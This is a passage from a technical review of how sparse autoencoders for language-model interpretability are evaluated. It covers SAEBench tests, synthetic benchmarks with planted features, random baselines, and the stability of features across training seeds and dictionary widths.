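Neither score depends on what the features are. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) describe an infinitely wide SAE with an L0 of 1. It could reconstruct every activation perfectly by giving each one its own feature, but it would be a lookup table and explain nothing. Absorption is a milder version of the same problem, since an SAE can become sparser without reconstructing any worse if its general features fail to fire on some of the inputs they should cover. Karvonen and colleagues therefore treat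 good reconstruction at a given sparsity as necessary but not sufficient for a good SAE.

### The SAEBench tests

SAEBench is now the standard set of tests for SAEs. Three of its eight measures are recovered loss, an automated explanation score and a version of the first-letter absorption test that also counts partial absorption. The other five use concepts that people have labelled in advance.

Sparse probing tests whether a few features are enough to recognise a concept, such as a language or a positive product review. The experimenter picks the *k* features whose average activation differs most between texts with and without the concept, and trains a linear classifier on them. If *k* is 1, accuracy is high only if one feature tracks the concept.

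RAVEL tests whether an intervention can change one fact without disturbing related ones. The experimenter uses the SAE to encode the model's activations at the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo", learns which features to copy from Tokyo to Paris, and returns the edited activation to the model. Ideally, the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The score averages how well the edit changes the chosen attribute and how well it preserves the others.

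In the unlearning test, the experimenter finds features that are active more often on biology texts than on Wikipedia and sets them to negative values whenever they activate. If the SAE is good, the model then fails questions about hazardous biology but still answers questions on other subjects.

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on deliberately biased data, for instance biographies in which all the doctors are men. The classifier learns a mixture of profession and gender. The experimenter ablates the features most associated with gender and measures how far the classifier's accuracy on profession recovers. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) trains one classifier per profession and ablates the features that matter most to one of them. The score is the drop in that classifier's accuracy minus the drop in the others' accuracy. Both tests use ablation because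 it removes a concept's influence only if the experimenter has found all the features that carry it.

Karvonen and colleagues ran these tests on more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, with widths from about 4,000 to 65,000 and L0 from 20 to 1,000. On Gemma-2-2B, at an L0 below 100, BatchTopK SAEs had the best recovered loss and Matryoshka SAEs came fifth. But at an L0 between 40 and 200, Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight measures: absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. A researcher who chose by reconstruction would therefore have rejected the Matryoshka design. The original L1 design was worst on recovered loss and four other measures, though it had the best single-feature probing scores at an L0 above 200.

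Wider dictionaries improved recovered loss and explanation scores, but for every design except Matryoshka they made absorption worse and mostly lowered SCR. No single L0 was best for every test. Explanation scores were better at low L0, while TPP and RAVEL scores were better above 400, which is far denser than most published SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise. They advise against combining the measures into one number because the weights would be arbitrary.

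The ranking also depends on the language model. On Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, Matryoshka SAEs lost their advantage on SCR. Karvonen and colleagues think small models may represent concepts like profession too weakly for the test to work.

### Data with planted features

The toy examples of the previous section used synthetic activations with at most 50 known features. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses 16,384 features in a 768-dimensional space. About two thirds of them belong to trees in which a child can be active only if its parent is, and siblings are never active together. A few features are common and most are rare, some are correlated, and on average 34 are active at a time. The SAEs have only 4,096 features, because real SAEs probably also have fewer features than the model has concepts.

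The main measure of success, called feature recovery in this section, is the average cosine similarity between decoder directions and true directions, paired one to one. The second measure is the F1 score of each SAE feature as a detector for its closest true feature.

Matryoshka SAEs did best on both measures despite poor reconstruction, while Matching Pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction but poor recovery. Matching Pursuit SAEs select features one at a time. Each step finds the direction that best fits the activation, subtracts its contribution, and repeats this on the remainder. To find out why recovery was poor, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same features into fewer dimensions, so that they overlapped more. The other designs reconstructed less well, as expected, but Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed better while their recovery got worse, so they were using accidental overlaps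 between features to lower the error.

The best F1 score for any SAE was about 0.88, while logistic regression trained with labels for the 4,096 most common features averaged 0.974. Every concept here is a direction by construction, so the gap can't be due to concepts not being stored as directions, which is a common explanation for poor SAE results on language models.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) got worse results with a simpler set-up. They placed 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and gave TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs the correct width and L0. They counted a feature as recovered if some decoder direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. When the features differed in frequency, as they do in language, all four SAEs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43%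 of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most frequent. When the features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered three of the 3,200, although it still explained about 67% of the variance.

The two papers' results for Matryoshka SAEs conflict. When Korznikov and colleagues trained their own SAEs on the SynthSAEBench data, TopK came first of four designs and Matryoshka last. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who didn't include TopK, found Matryoshka ahead of BatchTopK and JumpReLU. The two teams used different training settings and not exactly the same measure of recovery, and it isn't clear which difference matters. Even when the true features are known, a ranking of designs can depend on how the SAEs were trained.

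### Do the standard measures track the truth?

Chanin (2026), a co-author of SAEBench, audited six of its tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and concluded that nobody should use two of the benchmark's measures.

One part of the audit used 35 SAEs of five designs trained on the SynthSAEBench data. Chanin built synthetic versions of the tests and checked whether their scores ranked the SAEs in the same order as feature recovery did. Sparse probing did fairly well, with rank correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 for concepts that the SAEs could be expected to represent at least partly. But it stops being informative when comparing good SAEs. With 16 features per classifier, almost every SAE had an accuracy above 0.99 on single features, while recovery ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

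The correlations for SCR and TPP depended on how many features the experimenter ablated:

| Rank correlation with feature recovery | 10 ablated | 100 ablated | 500 ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |
| TPP | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 |
| TPP, on rare features the SAEs had no room for | +0.42 | +0.75 | +0.71 |

With 500 ablations, better SAEs got lower spurious correlation removal (SCR) scores. Even with 10 ablations, an artificial SAE made from the true directions and activations scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) had a higher correlation with recovery on features the SAEs never learned, where there should be no correlation, than on features they could have learned.

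Chanin also followed four SAEs through training on Gemma-2-2B. Scores on SCR and TPP with 500 ablations fell as training proceeded, so choosing an SAE by these scores would favor an untrained one. Chanin then repeated each test five times on a single SAE to measure the noise in the scores. TPP with 50 ablations averaged 0.094, and two SAEs would have to differ by 0.083 for a single run of each to distinguish them reliably. For a newer version of sparse probing, which uses 113 datasets instead of five, a difference of 0.004 to 0.008 was enough.

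Most research on SAE design compares close variants, and most measures failed to distinguish these when Chanin tested them. The test used four kinds of Matryoshka SAE that differed in the number of nested dictionaries, with three random seeds each. Only seven of 34 scores differed between the variants by more than chance, and four of those seven were reconstruction measures. On many of the others, including single-feature sparse probing in its original form, a different variant scored best with each seed. Researchers can therefore measure reconstruction precisely, but this tells them little about features, and the more relevant measures are often too noisy to guide a design choice.

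Given these results, two of the five SAEBench wins for Matryoshka SAEs, those on SCR and TPP, count for little. The wins on absorption, sparse probing and RAVEL still stand, but Chanin could not check RAVEL or the explanation score against planted features because both need real language.

### SAEs trained on random models

One can also test a measure by applying it where there should be nothing to find. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights. Some copies had the weights from before training. Others had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, with or without the original token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input.

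Heap and colleagues scored machine-written explanations of 100 features from each SAE. They marked some tokens in new texts and asked a language model to judge from the explanation whether the marks showed where the feature was active. In many settings the scores for random models were close to those for trained ones, and the gap was narrower for larger models. Variance explained was often similar too. When, as a further control, every occurrence of a token got a new random vector, explanation scores dropped almost to chance.

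That last result suggests that random models do so well because they still turn each word into a consistent pattern. An SAE can then learn a feature for a single word, which is easy to explain. Heap and colleagues checked this by measuring how widely each feature's activation was spread across tokens. The spread grew in later layers of trained models, as one would expect if features became more abstract, while features in random models stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

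If features from a random model can match an explanation score, that score doesn't show that a feature reflects anything the model learned. The feature may only reflect the text. Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models. Their own measure of spread differed between trained and random models, although the average explanation score didn't show this difference.

### SAEs with random parts

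Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomised the SAE. In one version the decoder directions were random and never changed. In another the encoder was random, which largely fixes when each feature is active. In a third, called soft-frozen, the decoder could learn, but each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. These are the averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

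| | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Random decoder | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Sparse probing, one feature | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| RAVEL | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen SAE's explanation scores (0.88) were also close to the trained SAE's (0.90). Even with a random encoder, about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

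Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that their baselines "match" trained SAEs. Across two models and three layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better on variance explained in all 30 comparisons, on sparse probing in 21 of 30 and on RAVEL in 20 of 30. The soft-frozen SAE is also less random than it sounds, because its directions have plenty of room to learn. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that point, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Raising the minimum similarity to 0.95 lowered the RAVEL score only to 0.68, but this still allows a similarity of about 0.31 to a perpendicular direction, so that dictionary isn't random either.

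The fully random decoder's result is harder to dismiss, at least on sparse probing, where it scored 0.69 against 0.72. With more than 70,000 features to choose from, the experimenter will probably find one that happens to correlate with the concept, so a good probing score doesn't show that training found the right direction. RAVEL separates the two better on this layer, but on layer 19 of the same model every SAE scored between 0.49 and 0.51.

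Korznikov and colleagues recommend training these baselines alongside any new design and reporting the difference in scores on each measure. For example, a probing accuracy of 0.72 is well above the 0.50 expected from random guessing, but only 0.03 above a baseline that scores 0.69.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

A researcher with a practical task may care only whether an SAE does the job better than a simpler method, not whether its features are the true ones. Chanin cites three comparisons from 2025 in which SAEs did worse than other methods. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that classifiers built on SAE features did worse than plain logistic regression when labels were scarce, when some labels were wrong, and when the test texts differed from the training texts, all conditions where meaningful features might have been expected to help.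 Wu, Arora and colleagues, in *AxBench*, found SAEs inferior to prompting and to difference-in-means, which subtracts the average activation on texts without a concept from the average on texts with it. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar results on a safety-related classification task, and said in the title of their post that the team was "deprioritising SAE research".

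In SAEBench, every SAE was clearly better at sparse probing than a classifier given the same number of raw residual stream coordinates (the classifier's accuracy was 0.65). So SAE features are easier to use than arbitrary coordinates, but a direction learned from labels usually works even better.

In December 2025, DeepMind's team published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which describes its move away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda presented the change as a way to work on safety problems in today's models. The team now judges its work by proxy tasks, which are measurable problems that stand in for a safety goal. The post recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing or reading the model's written reasoning, and designing new ones only when these fail. A researcher may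 still use an SAE, but must first show that a probe or a prompt wasn't enough.

### The case for discovery

All these comparisons use concepts that someone has already labelled. Defenders of SAEs reply that SAEs are mainly useful for finding concepts nobody thought to look for. Unlike logistic regression, an SAE needs no labelled examples, and it produces thousands of candidate concepts for a person to examine. The standard tests can't settle whether SAEs are good at finding unexpected concepts, because labelled concepts are only a small part of what a language model represents, as Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge.

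This is a good reason not to dismiss SAEs for losing to probes, but it doesn't show that they succeed at discovery, and two of the results above are reasons not to assume it. In the synthetic data of Korznikov and colleagues, most SAEs recovered only the most frequent features, and a concept that people have overlooked is probably rare. SAEs trained on random models also produce readable features, so a surprising explanation isn't yet a discovery about the model, and each candidate needs its own test.

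*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* allows exploration if researchers limit the time they spend on it and check their findings on a proxy task. One commenter on the post objected that the most important breakthroughs are nearly impossible to justify in advance, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict the uses of their theories. The disagreement is partly about SAEs and partly about how long a science should be allowed to go without useful results.

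### Certifying that an SAE can stand in for the model

If an SAE's reconstruction loses something the model needs, an analysis of its features may leave out part of the behaviour it is meant to explain. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, propose a guarantee against large losses of this kind. They insert the reconstruction at one layer, run the rest of the model unchanged, and use this patched model to put an upper limit on the original model's expected loss:

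$$R(M) \le R(h_G) + \epsilon + \Delta\,\eta$$

$R(M)$ is the expected loss of the original model on new text. $G$ is the pool of features that were active on an earlier sample of text, and $R(h_G)$ is the expected loss of the patched model when it may use only those features. The term $\epsilon$ is the average absolute difference in loss between the original model and the patched model with all its features. The probability that a new text needs a feature outside the pool is $\eta$, and $\Delta$ is the largest difference in loss that can occur. (Mixing a little uniform guessing into the predictions keeps $\Delta$ finite.)

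The certificate includes a margin for sampling error because the three terms on the right are estimated from a finite number of texts. With 10,000 texts and 95% confidence, the margin is about 4% of $\Delta$. Measuring the original model's loss directly would give a tighter certificate for that model, but it would provide no information about the SAE.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal obtained informative certificates for GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. In Llama, later layers were much easier to certify because the SAEs reconstructed their activations better and errors grew less on the way to the output. The layer made little difference in GPT-2 Small.

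A certificate is "informative" if its limit is below the loss of a model that guesses uniformly among all tokens, which is 15.6 bits per token for GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000. An SAE could degrade the model badly and still meet this low bar, so the limit itself matters more than whether it counts as informative. The method also keeps a fixed number of features per token, whatever rule the SAE used in training, so it may certify a slightly different SAE from the one people study. Because the certificate depends only on loss, a dictionary with the wrong directions could get one by reconstructing well. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal state that they certify predictions, not the meaning of individual features.

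### Scoring the features that matter most

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) derives five requirements for a dictionary from its intended use, which is to explain a model's behaviour by attributing parts of that behaviour to particular features. This works best if features and concepts correspond one to one. The requirements are that each feature stands for one concept, no two features stand for the same concept, every concept has a feature, no feature is dead, and only a few features are active at once. Zhang and Wang call a dictionary that meets all five a basis of atomic interpretable units.

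Two of these requirements concern single features or pairs of features, so a score for the whole dictionary has to combine thousands of separate judgements. The usual method is a plain average, but SAEs use their features very unevenly. Zhang and Wang define the dominance of a feature on a token as its share of the total activation:

$$\rho_f = \frac{z_f}{\sum_g z_g}$$

In the median SAE examined, the ten most frequently active features accounted for 7.8% of the activation on each token, and in some SAEs they accounted for over 30%. The dictionaries ranged from 4,000 to 128,000 features. Suppose ten features account for 30% of the activation and have an explanation score of 0.4, while the other 9,990 score 0.9. The plain average is 0.90, but the average weighted by share of activation is 0.75.

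Across hundreds of SAEs, Zhang and Wang found that the dominant features were harder to interpret than the rest. They were also more redundant, with decoder directions that were more often nearly identical to another feature's. An SAE could therefore score well on existing measures even if the features that appear in most explanations were its worst. Sparser SAEs tended to have more dominant features, a pattern that held for 17 of 18 combinations of design and width among GPT-2 Small SAEs. Lowering L0 to separate concepts more finely may therefore concentrate activation in a few broad features instead.

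Zhang and Wang also point out that when researchers check an incomplete explanation on random text, it can pass without being tested. For example, a feature might respond to both Socrates and Los Angeles, and be active on one token in 10,000. A random sample of text will probably contain neither, so a judge who has the explanation "mentions of Socrates" will correctly predict every time that the feature is inactive.

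Their framework assumes that each layer has some appropriate number of concepts. An SAE with fewer features must omit or merge concepts, and one with more must duplicate concepts or leave features dead. Leask and colleagues found that dictionaries of different widths divide the same activations differently, which makes it doubtful that any single number is right. A researcher can still apply the five requirements after choosing a level of detail, but the assessment of an SAE will depend on that choice.

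## Do separate training runs find the same features?

SAE training starts from random weights, and its loss has many local minima, so two runs on the same activations can end with different dictionaries. If an experimenter reports that a model has a feature for legal citations, but a second run contains nothing like it, the claim may describe the training run more than the model. Several groups have measured how often features reappear, with results ranging from a few percent to nearly all, but they used different SAEs and counted matches differently.

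### Matching two dictionaries

An SAE's features have no natural order, so researchers pair features from two runs by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. The simplest rule gives each feature in dictionary A its nearest neighbour in dictionary B. Two features in A can then share a partner, for instance if A has one feature for commas and another for commas before "but", while B has only the general comma feature. The Hungarian algorithm prevents this by finding the one-to-one assignment with the highest total similarity. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that both rules gave almost the same set of matched features.

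The threshold matters more. Most studies count two features as the same if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7, which allows an angle of about 45 degrees. Directions that close are rarely unrelated, but they can still represent different features. In the earlier example of absorption, the merged direction $(p + c)/\sqrt{2}$ has a cosine similarity of 0.707 with the parent direction $p$. "Starts with S" in one dictionary would match the merged feature for "short" in another at a threshold of 0.7, but not at 0.75.

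Even for a single pair of SAEs, the answer can depend heavily on the measure. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues compared an SAE trained on 5 million tokens with one trained on 500 million. Matching by encoder directions and matching by decoder directions picked the same partner for 67% of features. The average decoder similarity of matched pairs was 0.45, and only 2% of features had the same partner under both methods with both similarities above 0.7. In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) call for routine reporting of consistency. They give a figure of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language models, which is an average similarity and not the share of features that match.

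### Changing only the seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 features on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changed only the random seed for the initial weights. The two SAEs shared 42% of their features under the strict rule that encoder and decoder must agree. For SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared.

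The share of unmatched features fell only slowly as more runs were added. With nine seeds, about 35% of an SAE's features still had no match in any other run. Some of these had convincing explanations. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its explanation scored 0.87. The feature it was paired with in another run had a different meaning, and their average similarity was only 0.10.

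Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features on GPT-2's residual stream and matched features across runs by decoder direction alone. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Roughly half the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and a tenth in at most 5%. These unstable features were active less often and tended to track surface patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their explanations, compared with 11% for stable features. Removing unstable features also harmed reconstruction and next-token prediction much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features.

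Some features may differ between runs because they are crowded into the same low-dimensional subspace. In a synthetic test, Gerasimov and colleagues planted 100 features in a 32-dimensional space, with 20 of them confined to a single plane. The other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, while those 20 reappeared about a quarter of the time. SAEs can find such a plane reliably and still divide it along different axes each time. In GPT-2, too, the unstable features of one run spanned much the same subspace as those of another, although this doesn't prove that all instability arises this way. A claim about a subspace may therefore hold across runs even when a claim about a single feature in it doesn't.

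Feature stability also distinguishes trained models from random ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable features fell sharply. Many explanations still scored well, as Heap and colleagues had also found.

### When the most important features are the least stable

The features that matter most to a model can be less likely than average to reappear in another training run. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked features by how much ablating each one raised the next-token loss. In five of the ten models, including GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5-7B, an average of 43 to 48 of the top 50 features had no match in another run, compared with an expected 19 to 27 for 50 features chosen at random.

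The cause is a few extremely large activations, which put more than 93% of the variance in these models along one direction. An SAE can reconstruct that direction with a single aligned feature, or with several partly aligned features whose other components cancel out. TopK training does not favor any one of these solutions, so each seed produces a different set of features. Ablating one of the partly aligned features leaves the others' components uncancelled, which damages the model's predictions and makes the ablated feature look important.

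Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, the share of top-50 features with a match rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Anyone who selects features by ablation effect should therefore first check how closely those features align with this direction.

The sparsity rule also has a large effect. In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that under 1% of features were unstable in SAEs with an L1 penalty, compared with 10% in a TopK SAE with K = 64. But the L1 SAEs explained less of the variance (83–86%, compared with 89%). Delisle and Tan got much of the benefit with almost no change in reconstruction by adding a small L1 penalty to a TopK SAE. Sharing among its top 50 features rose from 6% to 95%.

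Raising K makes TopK SAEs less stable. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Pythia-70M with three seeds at each of three values of K. The share of features that reappeared in both other runs was 64% at K = 64, 56% at K = 128 and 3% at K = 256. At K = 256, many features were rarely or never active, but even among the rest only about 16% were stable.

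Lim and colleagues also tried to predict stability without extra training runs. A classifier using six statistics from one SAE ranked a stable feature above an unstable one 87% of the time, compared with 61% for activation frequency alone. The best single predictor was a feature's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Features in crowded regions were more likely to reappear, which surprised the researchers. Matched features also fired on the same tokens, so crowding wasn't just making accidental matches easier. The classifier can help choose candidates, but it can't replace repeating the experiment.

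### Changing the width

When two SAEs differ in width, their features can't all match one to one, so Leask and colleagues developed stitching, which moves features from a wide SAE into a narrow one and measures the change in reconstruction error. They class a feature in the wide SAE as novel if its similarity to the closest decoder direction in the narrow SAE is below a threshold (0.7 for GPT-2, 0.4 for Gemma). Adding a novel feature usually lowers the error, because it carries information that the narrow SAE lacked.

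If the similarity is above the threshold, adding the feature usually raises the error, because the SAE now represents the same thing twice. Leask and colleagues therefore linked all similar features across the two SAEs and swapped each linked group as a whole. They went from a dictionary of 768 features to one of 12,288 by alternating additions and swaps, and both operations reduced the error on average.

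The second-narrowest SAE had 1,536 features, of which 657 were novel relative to the narrowest SAE. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure", and the most similar features in the narrowest SAE had a similarity to it of only about 0.3. The narrowest SAE's error was 0.59 higher on inputs where this feature was active than on other inputs, about twice the increase for the second-narrowest SAE.

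A second method, the meta-SAE, tests whether features from a wide SAE are indivisible. It trains a new SAE on the decoder directions of an existing one instead of on a model's activations. Leask and colleagues rebuilt 49,152 decoder directions from a GPT-2 SAE using a dictionary of 2,304 meta-features, with about four meta-features for each direction. A feature for rugby split into meta-features for sports, words starting with R, Ireland and sports leagues. As a check, they gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a feature's meta-features and asked which of five feature descriptions fitted best. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing.

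The meta-features resembled the features of an ordinary SAE of similar width, so many features in wide SAEs look like combinations of features in narrower ones. Leask and colleagues conclude that no width gives a complete set of indivisible features. However, the decomposition is partial, since the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the feature directions. It also doesn't show that GPT-2 itself combines these parts to represent "rugby".

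### A theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend the idea that a true set of features exists. They assume that every representation is a sum of at most K "atoms" from a fixed list, where K is small. If the inputs cover the possible combinations of atoms richly enough, this list is unique in a strong sense. Any smaller dictionary that still described every input exactly would need at least twice as many features for some inputs.

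Real SAEs are probably too narrow to hold every atom. The recovery principle states that they still find the most common ones. Let $p_i$ be the fraction of inputs that contain atom $i$, and number the atoms from most to least common. An SAE of width $m$ recovers atom $i$ if

$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j > m} p_j$$

where $C$ is a constant. The sum is the total frequency of the atoms that don't fit in the dictionary. It shrinks as the dictionary grows, so more atoms pass. The proof requires the right sparsity, a loss close to the best possible, and no two atoms that always occur together, though a second theorem covers hierarchies of parents and children. The guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the $i$-th atom falls as $1/i^2$, a dictionary must become four times as wide to double the number of guaranteed atoms. Simulated SAEs recovered far more than that.

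Peng and colleagues derive three predictions. Many features in a narrow SAE should have matches in every wider one. SAEs trained on different sets of texts should share the features that are common in both sets. And a wide enough SAE should contain both general features and their specific versions, so a general feature lost to splitting should reappear as width increases.

They tested these predictions with TopK SAEs of nine widths, from 512 to 131,072 features, on two embedding models, Gemini and Nemotron. An embedding model turns a whole text into a single vector. Of the features in the 4,096-wide SAEs, 73% (Gemini) and 69% (Nemotron) had a match in all five wider dictionaries. When the researchers matched features by the correlation of their activations, 60% and 66% also had matches, which is reassuring because a decoder threshold of 0.7 can match features that are related but not the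 same. In the test of the second prediction, SAEs trained on different text collections shared 26–59% of their features, while principal components, the directions of greatest variance, had an overlap of at most 15%.

For the third, they looked for features that identify word prefixes, the locations of cities, and groups of species. On average, detection was best at the two largest widths for both general and specific categories. The Gemini feature for words beginning with "a" shows a general feature disappearing and coming back:

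| SAE width | Active on "ab" words | Active on "ap" words | Active on "as" words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

Peng and colleagues explain the middle row with "molecules", learned directions that combine several atoms to save space. But the widest SAE also had more active features per text (a higher L0), and the dip disappeared when they gave the narrower SAEs the same number. An L0 that was too low may therefore explain the lost feature better than a dictionary that was too narrow.

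### Do embeddings explain the disagreement?

Both groups find features that persist across widths, features that are new, and features that are combinations. They disagree about whether the combinations would disappear in a large enough SAE. The GPT-2 dictionaries of Leask and colleagues don't settle this, because their width grew 128-fold while their L0 stayed between 35 and 44. On Peng and colleagues' account, increasing width this much while L0 barely changes tends to produce combinations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's evidence that features mix at low L0 supports this.

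A missing general feature is only weak evidence against the theory, because one can always blame the width or the L0, whose right values are unknown. Raising L0 isn't a simple remedy, since three of the studies above found that it made TopK SAEs less reproducible. When Peng and colleagues raised K from 32 to 128, the share of 4,096-wide Gemini features that persisted fell from 73% to 59%.

The kind of activation could also matter. An embedding summarises a finished text, so a short list of topics may describe it well. A residual stream also has to hold information that later layers need, and it often contains the massive activations that Delisle and Tan studied.

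The seed comparisons suggest that this is only part of the explanation. Between two Gemini SAEs that differed only in seed, 92% of features matched at width 512, 87% at 4,096 and 54% at 32,768. The GPT-2 figure of 75% at width 16,384 falls between the last two. Paulo and Belrose's 42% is lower, but they also required the encoders to agree. Much of the apparent gap between stable embedding features and unstable language-model features may therefore come from differences in SAE width and matching rules. It is still unknown whether lost general features return in a residual stream, and Peng and colleagues suggest testing this next.

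### Does more data help?

Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million. On Gemma-2-2B, reconstruction and single-feature probing were close to the reference even with the smallest budgets. Scores for absorption, RAVEL and automated explanation moved up and down without a consistent trend. By these measures, extra data soon brought little benefit, but the share of features that strictly matched the reference kept rising:

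| Training tokens | BatchTopK SAE | L1 SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

An experimenter who stops training when the benchmark scores level off could therefore get features that would mostly change with more data. The table doesn't show how much of the remaining mismatch is due to data, because the comparison lacks a second 500-million-token run. The table may also overstate agreement between independent runs. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matched features have the same index in both SAEs, which would be unlikely unless the runs started from the same weights.

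Much longer training doesn't eliminate unstable features either. In Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 experiments, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8% by 10 billion tokens.

### What a sound repeat involves

Intervening on features with similar directions in two SAEs can have different effects. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained five SAEs in each of three settings on the image models DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li ablated a feature, separately ablated its match from another seed, and compared the two changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the changes was at most a quarter of the first change's squared size. The pass rates in the three settings were 12%, 41% and 70%. In the worst setting, 512 pairs had encoder and decoder similarities both above 0.7, and 208 of them failed.

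The same comparison at the layer where the ablation takes place shows why. There the relative squared difference is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

where $c$ is the similarity of the decoder directions, $\rho$ is the cosine similarity of the two features' activations across tokens, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall activation sizes. With $r = 1$ and both similarities at 0.9, the result is 0.38, which already exceeds the limit of 0.25. With a decoder similarity of 0.7 it can't fall below 0.51, however well the activations agree. This cheap calculation predicted the outcome of the full test for about 99% of pairs.

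A claim about "the feature for X" therefore needs to be tested on several SAEs that differ only in seed, to check whether the feature's direction, activations and effects recur. The experimenter should fix the test texts, the intervention and the pass mark before training the SAEs. Public collections may not be suitable, because their SAEs can share a seed. DeepMind's team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same one.

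Retraining with new seeds can't reveal errors that lower the training loss. If absorption lowers the loss, the "starts with S" feature may fail to fire on the same S words in every run, and it will look stable despite being faulty. The repeat runs should therefore also include a narrower and a wider dictionary, and more than one L0.

The experimenter can look for the feature in each new SAE by matching decoder directions and activations on fresh text, or by rerunning the original search from the beginning, which shows what someone who had started with that SAE would have reported. The intervention should then affect each prompt much as it did with the original SAE, since equal averages can hide opposite effects. Shuffled pairs provide a baseline. None of Li's 4,608 passed, so a pass in that test was very unlikely to be due to chance.

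The experimenter should report how many runs contained a match, such as "four of five seeds and two of three widths", along with the matching rule and threshold. If a wider dictionary has split the feature, the experimenter can test the narrower features as a group, but this won't turn every failure into a pass. In Li's tests, replacing the single match with up to eight features hardly raised the number of passes.

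When a repeat fails, the original ablation is still a valid measurement of the effect of removing that vector from the model, but the experimenter can no longer call the vector *the* model's feature for X. A failed repeat is a concrete reason to follow Barez and colleagues' recommendation to present SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition among several.

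## How does a feature become a claim that can be tested?

Even a feature that reappears in every training run is only a direction with a record of where it was active. To learn about the model from it, an experimenter has to state what the feature responds to or does, then look for evidence against that statement. A dictionary can hold more than 100,000 features, so language models now do most of the describing and testing.

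### Explanations written by a language model

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the usual method for explaining features and scoring the explanations, though it used GPT-2's neurons instead of SAE features. GPT-4 wrote an explanation of each neuron, then used it to predict the neuron's activation on each token. The explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. OpenAI published explanations for all 307,200 neurons, and the vast majority scored poorly. Over 1,000 neurons (about 0.3%) had explanations that scored at least 0.8, but most of these neurons were not very interesting.

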